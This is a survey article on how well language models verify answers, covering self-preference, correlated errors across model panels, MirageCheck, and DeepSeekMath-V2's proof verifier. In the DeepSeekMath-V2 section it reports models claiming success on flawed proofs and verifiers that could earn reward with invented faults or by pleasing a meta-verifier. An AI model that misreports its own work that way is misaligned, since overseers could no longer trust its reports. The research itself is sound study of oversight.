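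In the controlled test, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer 33% of the time and another model's wrong answer about 38% of the time. Some larger models still preferred their own wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answer 65% of the time and another model's about 42% of the time.

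The analysis in *Verification Mirage* allows each verifier's leniency to vary by question, which should remove some of this problem but may not remove all of it. The paper doesn't claim to identify the mechanism, and mentions both shared blind spots and answer style as possible explanations.

For a user checking whether a claim is right, the two explanations have the same result, because a model's false claims are all ones it got wrong, but they suggest different remedies. If the model responds to its own style, rewording the claim might help. If it can't detect the mistake, it will accept the reworded claim too, and the user needs a verifier that makes different mistakes, perhaps a model from another developer.

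The evidence from the medical questions favours the blind spot. Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, so the mistake could not anchor them. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, the figure was 75.7%, while another 16.0% of the new answers had a different or unclear error and only 8.3% were right.

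### Nine votes and five rounds

Asking the model more times didn't solve the problem. On two of the collections, the researchers asked for nine verdicts on each answer and took the majority. They also had the model answer the question nine more times and accepted the original answer if enough of the new ones agreed with it. In the 1,103 cases where every method they compared returned a verdict, the majority vote accepted 76.0% of wrong answers and 89.2% of right ones, for a likelihood ratio of 1.17. The second method accepted 99.6% of wrong answers and 98.8% of right ones, so the new answers' agreement with the original was worth nothing as evidence. These cases were fewer than half of the 2,400 in the test and may not be typical, but the result is what we would expect if a model usually repeats its mistakes.

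Developers also feed a model's verdicts back to it, hoping that its answers will improve over several rounds. In the five-round version of the experiment, a fresh verifier judged the current answer in each round, and the model answered again after receiving the verdict and explanation. Depending on the collection, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that began wrong were wrong but accepted at the end, and between 1.5% and 5.9% were right.

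Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the models must have lost more right answers than they gained. The prompt for a new attempt may have contributed, because it asked for "a corrected answer" even when the verifier had accepted the previous one. Even so, when the verifier wrongly accepted an answer, the model had no reason to look for its mistake, and the verifier's explanation could only make the mistake seem better founded.

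### Turning an answer into something to look for

Jin and colleagues concluded that the models needed a more specific task than judging the answer again. Their proposed fix, MirageCheck, uses the same model throughout and applies only to answers the verifier has already accepted.

Suppose a model is asked whether a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, and the verifier has accepted the answer "no". The model then answers the question again in a fresh context, without seeing that answer. This time it answers "yes", which gives MirageCheck a conflicting answer to compare with the original.

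In the next step, which the researchers call Contrast, the model receives both answers without the image and writes a neutral question about something visible that would tell them apart. Doctors usually consider a heart enlarged if it is wider than half the chest, so a good question would be how wide the heart is compared with the chest.

In the next step, Measure, the model receives the image and the new question in a fresh context, without either answer. It might report that the heart takes up about 60% of the width of the chest, and that observation is then fixed. In the last step, Bind, the model receives the observation and the two answers in random order, but not the image or any indication of which answer came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports. Here it picks "yes", so MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance. If the heart had taken up 40%, the acceptance would have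 stood.

The model uses the rival answer to choose what to look for in the image, then uses what it observes to decide between the two answers. Hiding both answers during Measure, the step in which the model examines the image, made a modest difference. When the researchers let the model see them, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose by about 3 percentage points.

The table gives each model's acceptance rates before and after the repair, averaged over the five collections. The true acceptance rates and likelihood ratios follow from the published figures, as they did for Qwen3-VL above.

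| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 70.3% → 54.1% | 56.5% → 29.1% | 1.24 → 1.86 |
| Lingshu | 80.2% → 52.1% | 66.8% → 27.7% | 1.20 → 1.88 |
| Phi-4 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 46.4% → 37.6% | 1.38 → 1.51 |
| Gemma-4 | 93.3% → 78.3% | 86.9% → 55.3% | 1.07 → 1.42 |
| MedGemma | 83.1% → 67.8% | 77.4% → 51.8% | 1.07 → 1.31 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 97.2% → 77.5% | 91.9% → 67.0% | 1.06 → 1.16 |

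The ratio rose for every model, so MirageCheck did more than make the verifiers stricter, but every ratio was still below 2. A "yes" from Qwen3-VL with MirageCheck would raise a claim's probability from 10% to about 17%.

By these figures, models using MirageCheck still accepted 44.8% of wrong answers on average. The average is 39.5% in the paper's results by collection, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. With the best competing method, the models accepted about 59%. MirageCheck also led them to reject many more right answers, and it needed about nine requests per question. On MedXpert-QA, a collection of expert-level questions, it didn't help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

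In the five-round experiment, MirageCheck prevented the loss in average accuracy, which stayed almost exactly where it had started, at 41.3%. The share of initially wrong answers that received at least one wrong acceptance fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, but MedGemma did worse than before on three of the five collections.

It is also not entirely clear why MirageCheck works. On one collection, the researchers tried a simpler rule: withdraw an acceptance whenever the model's new answer differs from its old one. This lowered false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%, whereas MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%. MirageCheck must therefore have withdrawn many acceptances when the model would have repeated its answer if asked again in the ordinary way. The published description starts from a disagreement between answers and doesn't explain where the rival answer comes from in those cases.

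An accurate observation didn't guarantee a correct verdict, either. In a small test with 40 images, models had to judge whether the centre of a region lay to the left or right of the middle of the image, or above or below it. Five of the models gave a correct verdict 48% of the time without help, and only 57% of the time when the researchers gave them the exact coordinate that determined the answer.

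### Larger models and easier checks

Results like that last one depend a good deal on the models tested, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. Medical images are also unusually hard for these models. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for ordinary ones. And every question had a short, known answer that could be checked against the image, which is seldom true of a new scientific theory.

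Much stronger models, however, do accept their own errors more often than other models' errors, in a task without images. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, showed models a program and a test and asked whether the program would pass. Running the program gave the true result. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, but it wrongly predicted a pass for 38.0% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9% of those failed by programs from other developers' models. Its "yes" therefore had a likelihood ratio of at most 2.6 for its own code and at most 53 for the other models' code.

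Part of that gap arose because GPT-5 wrote better programs, so its mistakes were harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a smaller effect, wrongly passing 29.7% of its own failures and 16.6% of unrelated models' failures. A few other models showed no effect.

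The effect nearly disappeared when the same models checked simple instructions such as "use no commas". GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its own 32 failures (22%), compared with 15% for unrelated models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guey and Bougault used the same set of instructions in their June 2026 study and also found no self-preference when models decided whether to accept corrections to their own drafts.

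The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A model can check whether a comma is there without repeating any of the thinking that went into the draft. To judge an X-ray or trace a program, it has to redo much of the original work, and it can make the same mistake again. Guey and Bougault also gave their models a specific correction, so the models didn't have to discover that something was wrong, which was the whole task in VeriMap.

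Their result is also tentative. It rests on 85 drafts, and they say it can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. In every model family, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 14% to 18% of the corrections, while the comparison models rejected 9% to 44%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. A model could therefore look open to correction of its own draft merely because its comparison models were strict. GPT-4o-mini, whose comparison models were lenient, rejected more corrections than they did, but the difference could be due to chance.

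When a model rejected a correction to its own draft, it nearly always cited a supposed flaw in the edit. The stated reason was a preference for the original in only 1 of 39 cases. But every edit in the main experiment was good, so a model that accepted all edits without reading them would have seemed perfectly fair. The researchers would have needed some harmful edits as well to learn what a model's acceptance was worth, and their first trial contained none.

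## Thirty-seven models checking one another

The medical models usually repeated their mistakes when they answered a question again. That is a problem for self-consistency, which treats a repeated answer as a sign that the answer is right. One alternative is to ask a different model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much that helps, and their results don't entirely match.

### What agreement among samples measures

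*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, introduced self-consistency, a way to get more right answers from a model. The model writes out its reasoning in several attempts at the same question, but only the final answers count towards the vote. This beat a single attempt on arithmetic and common-sense questions for all four models they tried.

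The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation for why agreement can be evidence that an answer is right. A hard problem can often be solved correctly in several ways, all of which give the same answer. Faulty reasoning can go wrong in many ways, so its answers tend to differ.

But the level of agreement only estimates how likely the model is to give that answer. If eighteen of the astronomer's twenty new chats named a standing wave, the reason could be good physics or a wrong idea common in the training data.

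*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement between answers predicts whether they are correct. In a graduate computing course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, in batches of 50 per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Higher agreement went with more right answers in every comparison, but the link was weak. It was generally stronger for AIME, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, than for GPQA, with 0.20 to 0.38. That fits the textbook explanation, because wrong answers to a contest problem can be spread across hundreds of numbers, while a GPQA question has only three wrong options.

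GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA, and its consistency meant the least. In 77% of its results, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in nearly half of those the shared answer was wrong. Its most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when agreement was that high, so high agreement had a likelihood ratio of:

(52/48) ÷ (48/52) = 1.17

The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did better when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% when agreement was high, so high agreement multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9. Newer models have overtaken both, but Ding saw a similar pattern in a small test of Claude models. Opus 4.7 agreed with itself more often than Sonnet 4.6 did, and its answers were wrong more often when they agreed (36% against 20%).

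Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options in 48 of the GPQA questions and asked again. The most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1-mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. When a model answers "C" fifty times, the agreement can therefore partly reflect a preference for the third option.

Agreement is still useful for deciding when to stop asking for more answers. A rule that stopped as soon as a consensus emerged needed 60% fewer answers and made no more mistakes. This saved money but didn't make the final answers more trustworthy.

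### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied verifiers that judge an answer instead of producing another one. They used 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine sets of questions ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. One model, the solver, answered each question. A verifier then received the question and the answer, wrote out its reasoning, and labelled the answer correct or incorrect. They compared verifiers by what they call verifier gain:

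verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all the solver's answers that are right

Suppose a solver gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and the verifier accepts 54 of those 60 answers (90%). If the verifier also accepts 28 of the 40 wrong answers (70%), then 54 of the 82 accepted answers are right. That is 66%, about 6 points above the solver's original 60%. If it accepts only 8 of the wrong answers (20%), then 54 of the 62 accepted answers are right. That is 87%, a gain of about 27 points.

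This is the odds formula again, with the solver's accuracy as the starting probability. Multiplying odds of 60 to 40 by a likelihood ratio of 90/70 also gives 66%. Verifier gain is therefore how many percentage points a "yes" adds to the chance that an answer is right.

A verifier's accuracy can be misleading. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

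Lu and colleagues also use the gain to predict what happens when a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts. This prediction can fail if the solver can't solve some of the problems at all. For example, a solver might always solve half of the problems and never solve the other half, with a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The gain is 32 points, but more attempts at the impossible problems can only produce a wrong answer that the verifier eventually accepts, so accuracy stays at 50%. In a test with 144 solver-verifier pairs and up to ten attempts per problem, the gain tracked the actual improvement, and more closely with ten attempts than with three. This difficulty doesn't affect someone deciding whether to believe a single accepted answer, because they only need the share of accepted answers that are right.

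### Same model, same family, other families

The main comparison used 21 models tuned to answer questions, from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1). Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, a little larger when it checked those of others in its family, and largest when it checked those of other families. The contrast was clearest among verifiers that were good at solving the problems. Better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

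In these results, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as separate families, although Alibaba developed both. The DeepSeek models have at most 72 billion parameters, so they must be the small versions of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by further training Qwen and Llama models. The benefit of checking across families in this study can therefore come from a difference in training, and doesn't always require a different developer.

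Comparing the gains also exaggerates the contrast. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is strong too, which leaves little room for improvement. When it checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Its gain is 25 points for a solver that is right half the time, but only 6 points for one that is right 90% of the time. An impartial verifier could therefore seem worse at checking its own answers than at checking those of other models.

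False acceptance rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on how many of the answers are right, though they still vary with how hard the mistakes are to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested verifiers on individual steps of solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, and GPT-5 did better on its own. Gemini may therefore have missed its own errors because they were the hardest to find, rather than because it was biased towards itself.

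Lu and colleagues' best evidence that resemblance matters comes from pairs of different models. They measured how alike two models' solutions were using a program that turns text into lists of numbers. Among 108 pairs from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and verification brought smaller gains. This is a correlation, which may arise because strong models both resemble one another and make subtler mistakes. It is consistent with the own-error dependence that Jin and colleagues measured with a more careful statistical control.

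The type of question also mattered, as it did in Stav and colleagues' study. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logical formulas and the two sets of mathematics problems than for factual questions or multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers).

### Why stronger models gained little from checking themselves

The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which were trained to reason at length, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something. Lu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models had already checked their work while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% of the older models' solutions.

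An invented example shows how this could happen. Out of 100 problems, a model gets 60 right on the first try, makes slips on 25 that it would catch if it checked, and gets 15 wrong in ways it can't detect. If it checks only when asked, it rejects the 25 slips but accepts the other 15 wrong answers. Assuming it accepts all the right ones, a "yes" raises the chance that an answer is right from 60% to 80%. Now suppose it checks as it works and fixes the 25 slips. It gets 85 right and 15 wrong, and when asked, it accepts all 100. A "yes" is then worthless as evidence, because the chance that an answer is right stays at 85%.

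If this is what happens, a good reasoning model's confirmation of its own answer adds little because the answer already contains most of what the model could contribute. The keyword counts show that such models do a lot of what looks like checking, but not that this caused the low gains, which could also come from the strong solvers having less room to improve. Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after the extra training. Afterwards, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but were more useful for checking answers from other model families.

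The explanation also doesn't cover the small DeepSeek model in Phalod's study, another poor judge of itself. That model chose among listed options by their probabilities and wrote no reasoning, so it could not have checked its work first.

Phalod's results ranged from a large gain to worse than chance, and sometimes depended on the wording of the prompt. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B's original probabilities scored 0.611, while its self-checks scored 0.548 with the standard prompt and 0.620 with a prompt that asked it to audit the answer. A user with one claim and one prompt can't tell which of these results applies.

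### Eight solutions and one choice

Models may also fail to recognise a right answer among their own attempts. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) had two models write eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems and then choose one. GPT-5.4-mini found the right answer at least once on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a right answer on only 36 (41.9%).

Jain reports that the model still recovered 36% of the improvement that its eight attempts made possible when it chose among them itself. That figure implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time, so choosing raised accuracy by about 7 points. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Taking the most common of the eight answers didn't solve the problem.

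Jain then had a model from another family choose the answer. A stronger model raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. Those changes are three more right answers and two fewer out of 86 problems, which is very little evidence. Jain also concludes that the gap between finding a right answer and choosing it grows as models get better at solving problems, but comparing two models can't establish a trend.

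There is good reason, though, to expect a weak outside judge to do harm. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge scored weaker models too high because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It scored stronger models too low because it marked their answers wrong on questions it couldn't answer. Such a judge would throw out the solutions a stronger solver most needed to keep.

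### When different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues mainly asked how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models tested on a set in which most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed.

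Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 49% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 20% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those. They are then both right on 60% of all the questions and give the same wrong answer on 12%, so an answer they agree on is right only 83% of the time. The 70% and the 20% are invented, but the 60% rate of choosing the same wrong option is the average that Kim and colleagues measured.

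Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for how accurate the models are:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. By this measure too, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Similarity also affected how models judged one another's written answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured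 models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy.

Shared training data could explain the overlap, but a badly chosen comparison can exaggerate it. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may come from questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Those errors would coincide even if the models had learned from different texts.

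Ding allowed for part of this in a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by accounting for which letters each model tends to choose when it is wrong. On the 14 questions that both models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 10 times, compared with about 5 expected. They were also confident in these answers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Asking a second model for a forecast therefore gave a less independent opinion than asking a second person usually would.

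### Nine votes worth about two

If two models share mistakes, a whole panel of them will too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes would carry as much information as the nine:

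effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models on the panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than the panel's majority answers overall, which were right only 72% of the time.

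Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same for a panel of 15 models:

| Task | Models | Majority vote right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

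Voting still has some use, because it protects against picking a bad model. The researchers knew which model was best only because they had an answer key, and somebody with a new question has to guess. On the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the vote often missed the right answer. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

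Sometimes no member of the panel has the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%. This was about two and a half times the rate Chen had estimated from the correlations between pairs of models, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a large panel fails together. When the models had to answer GPQA questions without options to choose from, all of them failed on the same 12.7%.

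Voting can't produce the right answer to those questions, because all 67 models missed them. But the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case their disagreement would at least have been a warning. The answer key may also have been wrong in a few cases, which would make every model appear to miss the question.

### A different checker or a better one

Someone who wants a second opinion on a claim can look for a verifier that differs more from the first model or for one that makes fewer mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a formula that compares the two. If p₁ and p₂ are the false acceptance rates of two verifiers and r is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

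p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the share of false claims that both verifiers would accept if their errors were unrelated, and the rest is the overlap added by correlation. If two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, they both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found within model families for one of their methods, they both accept 9.8%. Replacing one verifier with an equally accurate model from another family lowers the correlation to about 0.26 and the overlap to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second verifier that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers the overlap to 6.3%.

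Gorbett and colleagues found much the same. They tested 15 open models from five families on a fixed set of true and false claims, training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its written answers. With one type of classifier, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairs from different families did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

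This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who recommend verifiers that "think differently" from the solver, but the two studies tested different things. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, neither model had written the claims, so neither was judging its own mistakes. Lu and colleagues' verifiers judged answers that a model had produced, and the worst results came from models checking themselves. Both studies support using a verifier other than the model that produced the claim, and choosing it more for its accuracy on that kind of question than for belonging to a different model family.

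There may be a better way to choose models that differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They ran pairs of responses through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns, and corrected for the texts' length and the characters in them. Models whose texts had less in common by this measure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the link was modest.

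Groups of five models chosen this way reached a wrong majority answer on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally capable groups. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning helped less.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no answer key. The user asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

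On three of the sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. The test could prove only 2% to 11% false. In most of the remaining cases, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer to someone who doesn't know which claim is true.

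## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to find faults in its own proofs

Most of the models in these studies had no special training in judging their own work, and their approval was usually weak evidence. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train this skill. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and searches them for faults. Human experts judged its proofs of 20 out of 24 competition problems completely correct, and all 20 had first passed 64 of the model's own checks.

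Before DeepSeekMath-V2, developers had mostly trained models in mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. This method doesn't suit proofs, which often have no final number to check. It can also reward faulty reasoning that reaches the right number. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained this way often called a proof valid even when it contained an obvious error.

### Learning to mark a proof

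The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians marked a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound argument with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier, also a language model, read a problem and a proof, listed any faults and gave its own mark. Its reward depended on how close it came to the mathematician:

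score reward = 1 − |verifier's mark − expert's mark|

ChatGPT's training rewarded what people preferred. Here, a verifier that calls a worthless proof perfect earns nothing.

Under this formula, a verifier can correctly give a bad proof a mark of 0, justify it with an invented fault, and still receive the full reward. To prevent this, the team also had mathematicians score the verifier's criticisms on whether the faults were real and whether they justified the mark. The team used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

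The average quality score of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its marks stayed the same. The meta-verifier assigned the quality scores, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that this particular model scores highly.

### What an honest failure earns

Next, the team trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's mark as the reward. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found faults. They therefore began rewarding the assessment as well:

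reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × mark for the self-assessment

The self-assessment scores well if the model's mark for its own proof matches the verifier's and the faults it lists are real. The formula gives these maximum rewards:

| Verifier's mark for the proof | Model's own mark | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
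| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that has written a flawed proof earns a higher reward if it reports the errors than if it claims the proof is correct, and a higher reward still if it fixes the proof before answering. The prompt also says that presenting a wrong solution as correct is the worst possible response, and includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know".

These rewards don't require the model to be very certain before it marks its proof as correct, though. Suppose it thinks the proof is either perfect or worthless. Claiming a 1 then earns a higher reward on average than admitting a 0 if the model thinks the chance of perfection is above 50%, so a single favourable mark may mean only that the model thinks the proof is probably right. The model's mark also has to match the verifier's, so the training rewards honesty only as far as the verifier is accurate.

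### Where the human labels stop

As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Mathematicians first labelled these with help from the verifier's criticisms, and the team then automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported error several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If it confirmed no errors, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

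In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figures. If a proof contains a flaw that the verifier consistently fails to detect, the procedure labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns from that label. The experts' earlier marks limit how much these wrong labels accumulate, but only for the kinds of error those experts saw.

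### Sixty-four readings

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight of the analyses, preferably ones in which it had found faults. From each pair it wrote an improved proof. It repeated this process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

Requiring 64 approvals in a row is much stricter than repeating the check until the model approves a proof, because a single objection is enough to fail it. If the model notices a certain flaw in only 5% of its readings, and the readings are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 will catch it. But the rule can also reject sound proofs. If the model objects to a sound proof in just 2% of its readings, that proof has only a 27% chance of passing all 64. The method therefore needs a verifier that rarely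 reports nonexistent faults, which is why the meta-verifier was used.

More readings won't expose a flaw that the model always misses. The search also creates many chances for a wrong proof to pass, since it can write 512 new proofs per round, or more than 8,000 in total. If one wrong proof in a thousand could pass, a long search would probably produce one that does. The readings alone can't show whether that happened, so the experts' grades matter a great deal.

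### How the experts graded it

The experts graded the model's highest-scoring proof for each problem in three competitions:

| Competition | Problems | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 12 | 11 | 98.3% |

Both Olympiad scores were good enough for a gold medal. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. On the four problems it didn't fully solve across the three contests, it typically pointed out real faults in its own proofs.

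A good verifier should do this, but four failures are too few to measure a false acceptance rate. Even a verifier that accepted half of all wrong proofs would reject four out of four about one time in 16. The paper's other comparisons are weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 further problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading, and DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to get high scores from it.

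Experts also graded the model on IMO-ProofBench, Google DeepMind's set of Olympiad-style problems. It scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. By February 2026, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which also checks its own proofs, had reached 95% on the advanced half.

In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The best AI score a year earlier had been 35 out of 42. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that RedNote submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading, and that only seven of the 666 human contestants got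 full marks. An investor who tried the same problems on four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that all four got full marks.

### Two hundred answers to one problem

A model not specially trained as a verifier can also judge its own work fairly well if it has many answers to compare. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, write 200 solutions to each problem and check each one up to 50 times. In every check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting steps and proofs, then looked for errors. If the three best solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

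| Test | One attempt | Most common of 200 answers | Answer chosen by self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (one exam) | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave 601, the correct answer. The model approved the correct solution in 98% of its checks, but it approved no solution with the answer 1 in more than 36%. Choosing the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, would have given 1, so the model's checks provided information that counting answers could not.

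Zhao and colleagues also measured error rates against known answers, with 20 checks per solution. On difficult MATH problems, the model rejected 14% of correct solutions and accepted 17% of wrong ones, so its approval had a likelihood ratio of 86/17, or about 5. On AIME problems, both error rates were 7%, for a ratio of about 13. The AIME figures come from only six problems, and the researchers set the pass mark to balance the two kinds of error, so a new set of problems might give a lower ratio. Both ratios are still far above those of the medical models, which were all below 2.

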